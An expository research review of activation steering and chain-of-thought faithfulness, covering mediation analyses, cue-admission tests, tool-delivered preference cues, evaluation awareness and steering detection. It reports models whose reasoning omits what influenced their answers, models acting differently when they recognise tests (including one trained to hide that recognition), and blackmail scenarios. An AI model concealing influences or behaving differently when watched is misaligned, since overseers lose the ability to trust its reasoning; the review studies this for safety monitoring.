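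Confabulations show that steering can also change the reasoning itself. These texts may be rationalizations, written to support an answer that steering had already fixed. Alternatively, a direction for "plausible" could have made the model more likely to write that Messi plays basketball, and that false sentence could then have led to the answer. The baby Shark example has the same ambiguity, because the added direction was present at every step of the argument. Experiments that hold the text fixed can separate the two explanations.

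Steering probably does more than bias the answer directly, because Tak and colleagues saw similar shifts when they steered only the reasoning. They call this an initial comparison, made at a single high strength, and it concerned emotions and gambles rather than a direction taken from an early decision.

Esakkiraja and colleagues also steered Qwen3-4B with thinking turned off. On When2Call, the highest steering strength made the model add a tool call in 29% of cases without thinking and 62% with thinking, and drop a call in 18% and 49%, respectively. If the direction simply set the final decision, reasoning first should not make steering two or three times as effective. The reasoning may have amplified the effect of steering, though the model also generated more steered tokens when it reasoned, and their effects could have accumulated.

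A more direct test would be to add the direction only at the last token of the prompt, where the researchers had found the signal. If the answer still flipped, the early state would have influenced it. But that influence might have passed through the reasoning, and different reasoning might have led the model to a different answer.

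## Whether the effect of steering passes through the written reasoning

In the "play baby Shark" example, steering changed both the model's reasoning and its action. The new reasoning may have caused the tool call, only rationalized it, or done some of both. In statistics, a mediator is a variable through which part of a cause's effect on an outcome passes, and there is a standard way to measure how large that part is. Here, steering is the cause, the written reasoning is the possible mediator and the answer is the outcome.

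### Four conditions

To separate the two routes, a researcher has to test each of two texts with steering on and off: the reasoning the model wrote without steering and the reasoning it wrote under steering. This table gives invented flip rates for 100 hypothetical requests in which a model originally decided not to call a tool. A flip means that it now calls one.

| Condition | Steering | Reasoning before the answer | Flip rate (invented) |
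|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | Off | Old text | 5% |
| Steering with the old text kept | On | Old text | 20% |
| Steering with new text | On | Text written under steering | 60% |
| New text without steering | Off | Text written under steering | 45% |

Five decisions flip even without steering because the model samples its tokens at random. The rest of the calculation is subtraction:

total effect = 60 − 5 = 55 points

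direct effect = 20 − 5 = 15 points

indirect effect = 60 − 20 = 40 points

About 73% of the effect of steering (40 of 55 points) therefore passes through the text. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) defines the direct effect as the effect of the cause when the mediator keeps the value it would have had without the cause, and the indirect effect as the effect of changing the mediator while the cause stays on.

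The textbook also gives a second version of the indirect effect, measured with the cause (here, steering) switched off. In the example, this is 45 − 5 = 40 points, the same as before. The two versions can differ: if the new text without steering had flipped only 15% of decisions, the second version would give 15 − 5 = 10 points. Most of the text's effect would then depend on steering, perhaps because steering also makes the model less critical of a weak argument.

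The flip rates in the tool-call experiments compare only the first and third rows of the table, so they measure the total effect. The mediator can also be something other than text. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) steered whether a model declined to answer, and measured how much of the effect passed through the model's internal confidence and how much through its policy for acting on that confidence. Together, the two accounted for 93.3% of the effect. Simple differences in flip rates add up exactly, but the direct and indirect parts in that paper did not, because its statistical model was nonlinear.

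### What counts as direct

An effect of steering is direct in this sense if it occurs without any change in the written reasoning. Direct effects can arise while the model processes that reasoning, as well as while it produces the answer. If the researcher steers while the model processes the original reasoning, the activations at those tokens change too, and the model may give the same sentence more or less weight. Steering only at the answer tokens would exclude the effects that arise during processing of the reasoning.

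In the fourth condition, the unsteered network has to process the new text without the steered run's cache, but it may still not follow text that it would not have written itself. McKenzie and colleagues' unsteered model, for example, sometimes corrected the opening of a steered, off-topic response. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) found a similar problem in scenarios where a model could blackmail someone. Inserting handwritten sentences, or sentences from other runs, had little effect on whether it did. The effect was much larger when the researchers had the model generate many possible sentences at the same point and chose one with the intended meaning. When transplanted text has only a small effect, the reason may therefore be that the text didn't fit its new context.

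Steering can affect a model's answers through the written reasoning and also directly. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, found that the rewritten reasoning alone preserved part of a steering effect in a distilled R1 model. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), rotating a single activation per question led models to correct answers with far less written reasoning, so an internal change can sometimes substitute for written reasoning.

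### Moving reasoning to another prompt

Several groups have run mediation experiments with a hint in the prompt in place of steering. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, added hints such as a professor's opinion to multiple-choice questions and measured the probability p of the hinted answer. They looked at cases where the reasoning never mentioned the hint. With x for the question and c for the reasoning, and a subscript h for the versions with the hint, they calculated

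direct effect = average of p(x_h, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = average of p(x, c_h) − p(x, c)

The indirect effect is the second version from the textbook, with the cause switched off. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the indirect effect differed clearly from zero in all three small models and on all three sets of questions. Which effect was larger depended on the model and the hint. The direct effect was usually larger when metadata in the prompt stated the answer outright, and the indirect effect was usually larger when the hint was a pattern of black squares next to certain options. In Qwen3-32B, reasoning written under the metadata hint lowered the probability of the hinted answer. In such a case, the indirect effect opposes the direct effect, so the total would make both look smaller than they are.

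Macar and colleagues traced how a hint's influence builds up over the written reasoning. They chose 40 questions on which a hint made the distilled R1 model with 14 billion parameters more likely to give a particular wrong answer. For each question, they took one written chain of reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint from the question, cut the reasoning off after each sentence in turn, and had the model continue 100 times from each cut. The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually as they kept more of the reasoning, with no single decisive sentence. The hint seems to have biased many small choices, such as which fact to recall. The word "Wait" was 30% less common in reasoning written with a hint.

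Even reasoning about a different decision can outweigh the prompt. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes 396 cases in which researchers placed most of the reasoning from one decision after the prompt for another. The model chose the action that matched the transplanted reasoning in 68.9% of cases, compared with 98.5% when the prompt and the reasoning supported the same action. In the other 31.1% of the 396 cases, something other than the transplanted reasoning determined the action.

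Written reasoning may also help steering affect the answer. *When Steering Fails in Latent Reasoning* (2026) compares a model that writes out its reasoning with one that reasons in vectors before switching to words. Steering affected the first model's output far more than the second's, even though information about the task could be read from the vectors. The two models had different weights, however, so the lack of written reasoning may not explain the difference.

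### Changing the internal record of a written word

The words changed in all of these experiments. But the model computes later tokens from the activations at a word's position, not directly from the word. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) changed these activations and kept the word the same.

The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on puzzles in which a series of moves changes a state, training it to write down the state after every move. One part of the state is a bit, 0 or 1, that depends on the order of the moves. The puzzle had two versions, with rules from the mathematical groups Q8 and D8. At the token where the text gave the current bit, they added the average difference between activations for 0 and for 1, restricted to 16 dimensions of layer 12. The text might still show 1 while the internal record now corresponded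 to 0.

Because the rule for updating the state is known, this test shows whether the model applies that rule to the edited state or has only been pushed towards a particular answer. In a simpler, invented puzzle, the text says that a lamp is on, but the researcher has changed the model's internal record to "off". If the model computes from the record, it will write "on" when the next move is "press the switch" and "off" when the next move is "do nothing". Such a push would instead produce the same word after both moves.

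| Test | Q8 | D8 |
|---|---|---|
| Next bit follows from the edited state | 80% | 91% |
| The same with a random edit | about 2% | about 2% |
| Model follows the current move and not a conflicting continuation | 80% | 90% |

For the last test, the researchers copied in an activation from a real text with the opposite bit. The next bit in that text conflicted with the one the current move required. The model usually applied the current move, whereas it should have repeated the other text's next bit if the activation had only carried an answer. When the researchers kept the edited state and changed the upcoming move, the prediction usually changed to match.

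The edit also affected the model's final answer, which matched the edited state in 72% of cases for Q8 and 85% for D8 when the model had written the preceding states itself. A copy trained on the same puzzles and final answers, but without the intermediate states, stayed at chance when edited. Learning to write the states evidently taught the model to compute from them.

This result complicates the division into direct and indirect effects. The token was essential to the computation, but the researchers changed the next state without changing the token. In the four-condition design, this would count as a direct effect. A reader who knew the rule could see that the next state didn't follow from the written one, but couldn't see why. The puzzles are a favourable case, since a single token holds a single bit, whereas ordinary reasoning has no such exact rule for what should follow a sentence.

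### Ordinary steering vectors

Shih and colleagues then tested whether ordinary steering works in the same way. They used function vectors, which average the outputs of a few influential attention heads over prompts that demonstrate a task. On the Q8 puzzles, such a vector produced the intended next bit in 64.3% of cases, compared with 80% for the edit. But only 5.7% to 13.4% of the vector's squared length lay in the edit's 16 dimensions. The vector and the edit were therefore largely different changes with similar effects, which fits the earlier point that many vectors can have the same effect.

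They also steered two models on simple word tasks. Qwen2.5-7B had to put verbs into the past tense, and Llama-3.1-8B had to translate English words into Spanish. Each prompt contained ten examples with shuffled answers, so the examples no longer demonstrated the task. The researchers tried to restore the task using activations from a prompt with correct examples. When they replaced the last token's activation in the chosen layer and every later layer, both models preferred the right answer on all 64 prompts. The table gives the other effects as a share of that improvement.

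| Change at one layer | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Activation from the correct prompt | 1.4% | −1.5% |
| Function vector at its usual strength | 54% | 82% |
| Function vector shortened to the size of the natural change | 0.7% | 1.7% |

At their usual strength, the vectors were 77 times as long as the typical difference between the two prompts' activations in Qwen, and 26 times as long in Llama. They worked, but without recreating the state the model reaches when it does the task normally. In Qwen, even a vector for a different task worked at that length (67%), while a random one had less effect (18%). In Llama, only the vector for the right task worked.

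Shih and colleagues chose one task and one layer per model because steering was effective there, so the result may not be typical. Neither task involved written reasoning, but the result still shows that a model can give the intended answer under steering without its computation changing in the way the vector's name suggests.

### Patching towards a predicted answer

*Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane, 2026) compares two tests of whether a model relies on its reasoning, using the same problems for both. The usual test edits the text of the reasoning, while the other changes only the model's activations.

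The problems were chains of lookups among made-up names. For example, a prompt might state that Dalo's teacher is Fen and that Fen's neighbour is Mirt, and ask for the neighbour of Dalo's teacher. The model writes "Step 1: Fen" and then answers "Mirt". In a second version, Dalo's teacher is Sarn, and both versions state that Sarn's neighbour is Kesh. The researchers copied the activations from where the model wrote "Sarn" in the second version to where it wrote "Fen" in the first. If the model relies on that step, it should now answer "Kesh", even though the text still says "Fen". The model would rarely give that exact name if the copying had only disrupted its processing in a general way.

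In Qwen3-4B, patching layer 8 changed the answer to the predicted name in 76.9% of 851 cases. Putting the same activations in a random position did so in about 11%. Editing the text itself, from "Fen" to "Sarn", produced the predicted answer in 88.2% of cases. Only the text edit produced the predicted answer in 111 cases, and only the patch did in 14.

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text edits overstate how often stated steps matter, by 11.4 points overall and by about 20 on the shortest problems. A limitation of patching could also explain part of the gap. A text edit replaces the word at every layer, while a patch at layer 8 leaves the original word in the earlier layers, where later tokens may already have picked up "Fen". Patching the relevant fact in the prompt succeeded only 83% of the time, though that fact determines the right answer. If patching sometimes fails there, it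 probably sometimes fails for the written steps too.

The smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, relied less on its stated steps, at 54.8% overall. Its figure fell from 68.4% on problems with two lookups to 29.7% on those with six, while Qwen3-4B stayed between 75% and 79%. The researchers included only problems the model had originally answered correctly, so the smaller model must often have reached the right answer by a route the patch did not change.

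### The TrueThinking direction

Steering can also change whether a model uses a step that is already in the text. Zhao and colleagues' direction, which made models follow checks they had ignored, does this. They call it the TrueThinking direction, and they derived it from a score for how much each step affects the answer:

score = ½ (|effect with the earlier steps intact| + |effect with the earlier steps altered|)

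Each effect is the change in the probability of the model's original answer when the researchers slightly alter the numbers in the step. In a hypothetical example, a correct check raises this probability from 0.90 to 0.92 when the earlier steps are intact, and from 0.10 to 0.50 when they contain errors. The score is ½ (0.02 + 0.40) = 0.21. The first term alone would make the check look useless, although it can help recover the answer when earlier steps are wrong.

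Most steps score very low. In the distilled Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, steps averaged about 0.03 on AIME problems, and only 2.3% scored above 0.7. Even in Kimi-K2.6, with about a trillion parameters, around 35% of steps on MATH problems scored 0.005 or less. Zhao and colleagues call these steps decorative. That name slightly overstates the result, because the test changes only one step at a time, either alone or after altering everything before it, and two steps that could each replace the other might both score low.

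To compute the direction, the researchers took the mean activation at the end of steps that scored at least 0.9 and subtracted the mean for steps that scored zero. They steered only at the tokens of a step they had altered to contain an error. Adding the direction can turn a right answer wrong, as described earlier. Subtracting it should make the model ignore an error it had followed, turning a wrong answer right. The table gives flip rates on MATH at the best layer for each method, with the direction taken from a different set of problems.

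| Model | Right to wrong | Random vector | Wrong to right | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled Qwen, 7B | 49.8% | 2.0% | 69.2% | 30.2% |
| Distilled Llama, 8B | 14.0% | 5.0% | 54.2% | 47.9% |
| Nemotron, 1.5B | 59.5% | 21.5% | 56.3% | 44.6% |

The direction's effect is clearest when it makes a model use a step. Random vectors also correct many wrong answers, presumably because disturbing a false step in any way weakens its influence. For the distilled Llama model, subtracting the direction did only about six points better than a random vector.

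Adding the direction raised attention to the step's tokens by 193% on average, and subtracting it lowered attention by 32%. But multiplying the attention to a step by 100 at one layer was usually much less effective, so attention is probably not the whole mechanism. *A Case Study of How Intuition and Reasoning Interact in Language Models* reports a similar result in gpt-oss-120b, where one direction affected how much the model relied on its own reasoning.

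The written reasoning stays the same in these tests, so a mediation analysis would classify the whole effect of steering as direct. But steering changes the answer here by changing how the model uses that reasoning, so a large direct effect doesn't prove that the model bypassed it.

### Planted errors on easy and hard tasks

How much of a steering effect can pass through the text also depends on how much the model relies on the text. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, researchers put an error into one step of a correct solution, deleted everything after that step and let the model continue. The model could ignore the error, correct it openly or follow it to a wrong answer.

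Gemma-2-9B followed the error in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K, 22.3% on MMLU and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. It followed the error more often on tests where its original accuracy was lower (86.5%, 74.8% and 57.9%, respectively). Automatic labeling inflated the BIG-Bench Hard rate. In a random sample of those cases, human annotators found that the model followed the error 24% of the time, compared with 44% with the automatic labels, but the order of the three tests stayed the same. The clearest evidence that the model follows errors more often on harder questions comes from within MMLU, where all questions have the same format. The rate there ranged from 7.5% for high-school psychology to 53.7% for global facts, a hard subject.

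The researchers had changed numbers on GSM8K but inserted misleading statements on the other tests. They then tried both kinds of error on easy and hard arithmetic to separate the effect of error type from that of difficulty.

| Planted error | GSM8K | Multistep arithmetic from BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Changed number or operation | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| Misleading statement | 6.5% | 18.6% |

Errors spread more often on the hard task in both rows of the table. The paper attributes 98.8% of the variation that its statistical model explains to difficulty, and 0.8% to the kind of error. Judging by the table, the kind of error seems to matter more than that, at least on hard arithmetic. The statistical model treats multistep arithmetic as its own level of difficulty, and about 60% of the cases at that level had changed numbers, so it may count some of the effect of changed numbers as an effect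 of difficulty.

The distilled R1 model with 7 billion parameters followed errors much less often: 5.1% on GSM8K, 2.7% on MMLU and 16.8% on BIG-Bench Hard. For this model, the researchers altered steps after the closing think tag. The test therefore concerns the solution presented to the user and provides little evidence about the reasoning before it.

If models treat text written under steering in the same way, more of the effect of steering should pass through the reasoning on hard tasks. The lookup results are evidence against this, since Qwen3-1.7B relied on its steps less as the chains got longer. However, a problem with more steps is not necessarily harder, and the two studies changed different things, so there may be no single rule.

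### A steering effect that came from pooling

The same researchers tried to change whether Gemma-2-9B followed planted errors. They trained a probe on its activations to predict whether it would, then added the probe's direction at layer 21 while the model continued writing. Steering seemed to work at first, because the overall error rate rose from 5.3% at baseline to as high as 30.3%.

The rise came from pooling three groups of examples. There were 66 cases in which the model had ignored the error, 66 in which it had corrected the error and 66 in which it had followed it. Their error rates were about 0%, 0% and 94%, and stayed near those values at every steering strength. Their average is

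(0 + 0 + 94) / 3 ≈ 31%

whatever the direction or strength. A sample with only about 6% of its cases from the third group would average 5.3%, also without any effect of steering. Comparing the two averages thus compares different mixtures of cases. Looking at each group separately exposed the mistake, and a random direction gave the same flat results as the probe's direction.

Steering with a combination of eight directions did better. At the strongest setting, it flipped 14 of 57 cases in which the model had followed the error, but very few in which the model had ignored the error.

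Steering may still be able to control whether a model uses a step, even though the single direction failed to do so. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports that supplying reasoning from another version of the model clearly affected the answer to addition problems, while two attempts to change how the model carried digits by editing activations gave negative results. The paper similarly warns that these negative results do not show that the network lacks the information. Zhao and colleagues got other models to use or ignore steps by steering at the tokens of the step itself. The probe's direction acted on the continuation, after the network had already processed the error. It also had length 1 before scaling, so even the highest strength of 10 may have been a small change relative to Gemma's activations.

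## Whether the reasoning mentions what influenced the answer

Written reasoning can pass on an influence without mentioning it. In Macar and colleagues' experiments, reasoning that never mentioned a hint still pushed a model towards the hinted answer. Someone reading that text for an explanation of the answer would miss the hint's influence. To measure how often this happens, researchers add an influence to the prompt themselves, so they know what the reasoning should mention.

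### The cue test

The model answers a multiple-choice question twice. One prompt contains only the question, and the other also contains a cue, which is a hint towards a wrong option. If the model switches to that option, the researchers treat the cue as influential and check whether the reasoning admits it:

admission rate = influenced responses that admit the cue / all influenced responses

If a cue changes 40 of 100 answers to the hinted option, and the reasoning mentions the cue in 30 of those 40, the rate is 75%. The rate excludes the other 60 answers.

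In an early form of this test in 2023, Turpin and colleagues found that biases such as a suggestion from a supposed expert changed models' answers without appearing in the reasoning. In 2025, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, by Yanda Chen, Benton and colleagues, tested two reasoning models with six kinds of cue. When a cue influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39% of the time.

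Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested the same six kinds of cue on 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions from MMLU and GPQA Diamond. One cue, which only moved the target option to first place, changed few answers. The table shows the results for the other five.

| Cue | What the prompt contained | Admission rate |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier answer | A claim that the model had chosen this option in a previous conversation | 35.5% |
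| Professor | The opinion of a Stanford professor | 53.9% |
| Metadata | Tags that gave this option as the answer key | 69.9% |
| Grader | A statement that the automatic grader expects this option | 77.7% |
| Leaked key | A statement that the answer came from unauthorized access to the key | 79.4% |

The share of influential cues that a model's reasoning acknowledged ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained little of the difference. gpt-oss-120b's reasoning acknowledged 84.9% of influential cues overall but only 16.7% of those about an earlier answer.

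DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, almost twice the 2025 figure. Young's cues were more explicit, and the judge may have been more lenient. The choice of judge can change the rate substantially. When other researchers repeated the test on R1, a judge model from the period of the original study produced a rate close to the original, while a newer judge produced a much higher rate for the same texts. Young's own data contain a similar gap. For the professor cue, counting any matching keyword gave 97.3%, while using a judge to assess whether the reasoning depended on the cue gave 53.9%. Much of the reasoning evidently mentioned the professor without presenting the professor's opinion as a reason for the answer.

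A keyword search also found the cue in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers. For gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93.0% and 0%. Young suggests that models suppress the admission in their answers, but they may leave it out because they keep their answers short. Either way, a user who sees only the answer usually won't learn about the cue.

Tests that use hints towards wrong answers may overstate how often a model's reasoning mentions what influenced its answer. Cornish and Rogers (2025), in *Examining the Faithfulness of Deepseek R1's Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, found that R1 acknowledged a strong harmful hint in 94.6% of cases but helpful hints in under 2%. R1 also rechecked its answers less when the hint was helpful, so the hint was affecting its reasoning. A hint that conflicts with the model's own working gives it something to discuss, whereas a helpful one may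 only lead it to check less.

### Cues that arrive through tools

A model working as an agent reads emails, documents and search results as well as the user's message. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested whether a cue's source affects what the reasoning mentions. The cues revealed a person's preferences, such as liberal or conservative views, before the model wrote about a subject like a county vote on resettling refugees. The same text appeared either in the user's message or in a tool result. Some cues summarized the preference, and others were raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer it.

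They counted a response as open about the cue only if the reasoning stated an intention to tailor the answer to the preference. If F is the share of answers that follow the preference and V is the share of those with such a statement, then

unstated adoption = F × (1 − V)

With F = 0.5 and V = 0.6, for example, 20% of all answers follow the preference without a stated decision to do so.

In all 15 open-weight models tested, V was lower for tool results than for user messages, and lower for raw material than for summaries. The gap between user messages and tool results ranged from 0.08 for GLM 5.2 to 0.77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Raising gpt-oss's reasoning level increased V in every condition but did not close either gap. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap between user messages and tool results by at most 0.07.

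The model might have taken the same side in some of these answers without the cue. The researchers reduced this problem by leaving out cases where the model took a firm position without the cue, but they did not establish that the cue caused each answer. The differences are still a concern for anyone who monitors agents, because much of what influences an agent arrives through tools.

### Steering a model to mention cues

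Steering might make the reasoning mention what influenced the answer more often, without further training. Occhipinti, Abate and Schoots (2026), in *Probing and Steering Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness in Language Models*, found directions in the middle and later layers of reasoning models that partly separate faithful from unfaithful responses. When they steered along these directions, up to 46% of the unfaithful responses became faithful, with side effects below 5%. Directions from artificial texts worked about as well as those from the models' own reasoning.

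Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, asked whether such a vector still works with other cues and questions. They tested Gemma-3 4B, Gemma-3 12B and Qwen-3.5 9B with four cues: the professor, metadata, a grader and an insider tip. All four cues went with questions from GPQA, and the professor cue also went with questions from MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard. They built vectors in four ways:

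- the difference of means between responses that mentioned the cue and responses that did not
- the same difference, computed from template texts
- gradient descent towards text that mentions the particular cue
- gradient descent towards one fixed text in which the model resolves to consider the hints in the problem

They added the vector at every generated token and measured

change in mentions = (responses that gained a mention − responses that lost one) / all responses

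With the professor cue on GPQA, steering Gemma-3 12B added a mention of the cue to 22% of responses and removed one from 16%, a net gain of 6 points. Occhipinti and colleagues measured recovery only among initially unfaithful responses and reported losses separately, so their 46% recovery rate is not comparable to this net gain.

Gemma-3 12B gained 26 points on MMLU and 10 on BIG-Bench Hard. The two smaller models changed little overall. All four kinds of vector had similar effects, with gains of 24 to 28 points for Gemma-3 12B on MMLU.

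Where steering increased mentions of a cue, vectors built from other cues or datasets also increased them. On GPQA, a vector built from one cue raised mentions of another cue about as much as a vector built from that other cue. Vectors built from Qwen-3.5 9B's responses to MMLU or BIG-Bench Hard raised mentions on GPQA but not on the tests they were built from. Across all the models, a vector's gain on a new dataset had a correlation of 0.97 with the gain from a vector built on that dataset, but only 0.22 with the first vector's gain on its original dataset.

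This broad transfer suggests that the vectors do not depend on the wording of one cue. But a general disturbance to the model would transfer too, and the experiments did not test a random vector. The many lost mentions on GPQA suggest that disturbance accounts for part of the change there. Nguyen and colleagues also chose a separate layer for each combination of cue and dataset, so the choice of layer could explain part of the differences between datasets.

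### More admission, or more talk of cues?

Nguyen and colleagues found no sign that steering increases mentions of the hint by making it more prominent, which might also lead the model to follow it more often. On GPQA, Gemma-3 12B chose the hinted option in 71% of cases without steering and 70% with it, while the share of those choices in which the reasoning didn't mention the hint fell from 48% to 42%. On MMLU, that share fell from 31% to 5%.

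This looks like more faithful reasoning, which the same data can test further. If steering specifically made the model more likely to admit the cue's influence, mentions of the cue should rise mainly where the model followed it. The last row of the table is calculated from the published rates.

| Gemma-3 12B on MMLU, professor cue | Without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the hinted option | 32% | 35% |
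| Mentioned the cue when it chose the hinted option | 69% | 95% |
| Mentioned the cue when it chose another option | about 59% | about 86% |

Mentions of the professor's opinion rose by about 26 points where the model followed that cue and about 27 points where it did not. Steering seems to have made the model discuss the opinion whether or not the model adopted it. The extra mentions can be accurate, since a model may bring up an opinion to reject it. They make a reader less likely to overlook the cue, but they don't help the reader tell which answers depended on it.

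Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, measured exactly this ability. They asked models to end each answer by naming the information it had relied on. A suggestion counted as influential if the model gave the suggested answer with it but at most once in four attempts without it. If the model gave that answer at least three times without the suggestion, or did not adopt it at all, the suggestion counted as not influential. The score is the average of two rates:

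balanced accuracy = ½ (influential suggestions credited + other suggestions not credited)

GPT-5 mini credited 71% of influential suggestions, which would be a good result in an ordinary cue test, but it also credited 65% of non-influential ones. Its score was the average of the 71% it correctly credited and the 35% it correctly left uncredited. That came to 53%, barely above the 50% it would get by guessing. Nine of the eleven proprietary and open frontier models tested credited too few influential suggestions, between 1% and 31%.

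Training can make a model better at acknowledging what influenced its answer, but the improvement may not extend to parts of the output that weren't trained. A model trained to acknowledge influences in its reasoning scored 74% in its reasoning and 50% in its final statement. Zhou and colleagues instead trained four open-weight models, two of them distilled from DeepSeek-R1, to write accurate final statements, using labels based on each model's own answers with and without a suggestion. These models scored 85% to 90%. They had learned to predict when an answer depends on a suggestion, which is useful to a reader but doesn't require access to the process that produced the answer.

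Zaman and Srivastava argue that a missing mention may show only that the reasoning is incomplete, because no short text can list every influence. In their three small models, at least 80% of the responses that followed a hint did not mention it. They then sampled 128 responses per question and estimated the chance that at least one of k responses would mention the hint. When the hint was the professor's opinion, this chance reached nearly 90% in Gemma-3 4B with k = 16 but stayed below 50% in the other two models. When the hint was metadata or black squares next to the hinted option, more samples hardly raised the chance.

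So some omissions are due to chance, which is evidence against the idea that the model consistently conceals the hint. A user who sees only one response may still not see the hint mentioned. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* suggests a simpler explanation than concealment, which is that sentences in the reasoning mostly help the model reach an answer, and mentioning the hint may not help with that.

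Steering can also change the form of the reasoning. With one trained vector, gpt-oss-20b followed held-out instructions for formatting its reasoning 14.3% of the time, up from 1.6%.

### Awareness of being tested

A prompt can also influence a model by looking like a test, even if no one planted a hint. A model that recognizes this may behave differently than it would with a real user. Developers usually measure this evaluation awareness by counting how often the reasoning mentions a test.

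One model can identify tests more often than another but mention the possibility of being tested less often. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of two proprietary models by the UK AI Security Institute. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of tests and Opus 4.5 identified 12.5%. But Opus 4.6 mentioned the possibility unprompted in 2.3% of cases, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5.

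*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a similar separation in six models. Probes distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones with an AUC above 0.7, but their scores on individual prompts correlated at less than 0.19 with what the models wrote about being tested. Steering along the probe's direction still changed how often several models mentioned a test. Ward and colleagues' backtracking direction was also a poor detector but effective for steering.

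Steering can also change behaviour without a matching change in the text. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* (2026) studied a model fine-tuned to behave differently in tests, and separated directions for recognizing the situation from directions for choosing an action. Steering with a recognition direction made the model act more as it did in tests, without a proportional rise in statements about being tested. This shows that unstated awareness can affect behaviour, but because the model was trained to react to tests, it does not show how often this happens in ordinary models. Experiments that combined steering with ablation (removing a component) also suggested that stating the awareness reinforces the change in behaviour.

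Steering results also depend on any unintended features the direction contains. In Kimi-K2.5, a direction that contrasted fictional with real scenarios changed both the model's awareness and how harmful its behaviour was. A researcher who looked only at behaviour could easily attribute the whole change to awareness.

Knecht and colleagues (2026) changed statements about being tested in the written reasoning, rather than the model's activations. They tested eight open-weight models, including gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-R1, on safety, alignment, moral dilemmas and political opinions. They inserted a sentence about being tested into reasoning that had none, or cut the reasoning off before such a sentence and regenerated the rest until the model finished without one. For comparison, they inserted unrelated remarks about the model's own thinking, or regenerated the text from just after the original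 sentence.

Inserting the sentence a third of the way through the reasoning had almost no effect on the pooled results. Removing naturally occurring statements caused small shifts. On the political questions, a sentence at the start of the reasoning moved 11.3% of answers towards giving no opinion. The researchers suggest that models settle on the course of their answer early and mention the test afterwards.

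The small pooled effects have other possible explanations. Macar and colleagues found that handwritten sentences often have little effect because they do not fit their context, and the inserted sentences here were also handwritten. Models often wrote a new statement about the test after the researchers removed the old one, so their awareness of the test may have remained. The models already rarely behaved badly, which left little room for improvement. Pooling also hid some larger effects. For example, gpt-oss-120b's political answers moved 26.1 points towards the left-leaning option, while other models' answers moved towards giving no opinion.

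To study unstated awareness of being tested, researchers need to know when it is present. Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the sign § in its answer whenever it recognized a test, and to mention neither the sign nor the test in its reasoning. With a system prompt that reminded the model of its trained identity, the sign appeared in 99.7% of answers to MMLU questions and 14.8% of answers to real user requests. It appeared in only 5.0% of answers to a standard set of harmful requests, but in 94.3% when the system prompt added that this was an evaluation. When the prompt doesn't say so, the model seems to react mainly to questions that look like an exam.

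The researchers then tried to predict the sign from earlier activations, using ten linear probes, 22 measures based on translating activations into words, and a language model trained to answer questions about activations. None predicted it reliably. The researchers had built all these tools on the original model, so fine-tuning may have changed the representation that the tools relied on. The sign may also track exam-like wording more than general recognition of tests.

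### Whether a model can report that it is being steered

Steering is itself an influence that the reasoning could mention. It did not in the "play baby Shark" example, but the prompt there hadn't raised the possibility. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), researchers added a vector for a concept such as "bread" and asked the model directly whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about. In control runs they asked the same question without adding a vector, because otherwise a model that always claimed to detect something would get a perfect score.

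In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) trained seven models on 500 concepts to report such changes and tested them on 121 others. The table combines results from both studies, which used different vectors and strengths.

| Model | Reported a change when there was one | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B, base model | about 40% | 42.3% |
| Gemma-3-27B, instruction-tuned | 10.8% | 0% |
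| Llama 3 8B, trained to detect steering | 43.3% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, trained to detect steering | 95.5% | 0% |

The base model reported changes more often than the instruction-tuned one, but it reported them just as often when nothing had been changed. The ability to tell the difference seems to come from preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse responses. In OLMo-3.1-32B, false alarms fell to nearly zero only after that stage. Even after preference training, reports were often incomplete. In the setting shown in the table, the instruction-tuned Gemma model both noticed the change and named the right concept in only 4.6% of cases.

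Asking directly about a change also helps models detect it. Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-235B detected fewer changes and gave more false alarms when the prompt only asked whether they noticed anything unusual. Most steering experiments do not ask at all, so it is unsurprising that the steered reasoning does not mention the change, and this does not prove that the model contains no information about it. Adding a trained vector to Gemma-3-27B raised detection by 75 points on new concepts without meaningfully increasing false alarms.

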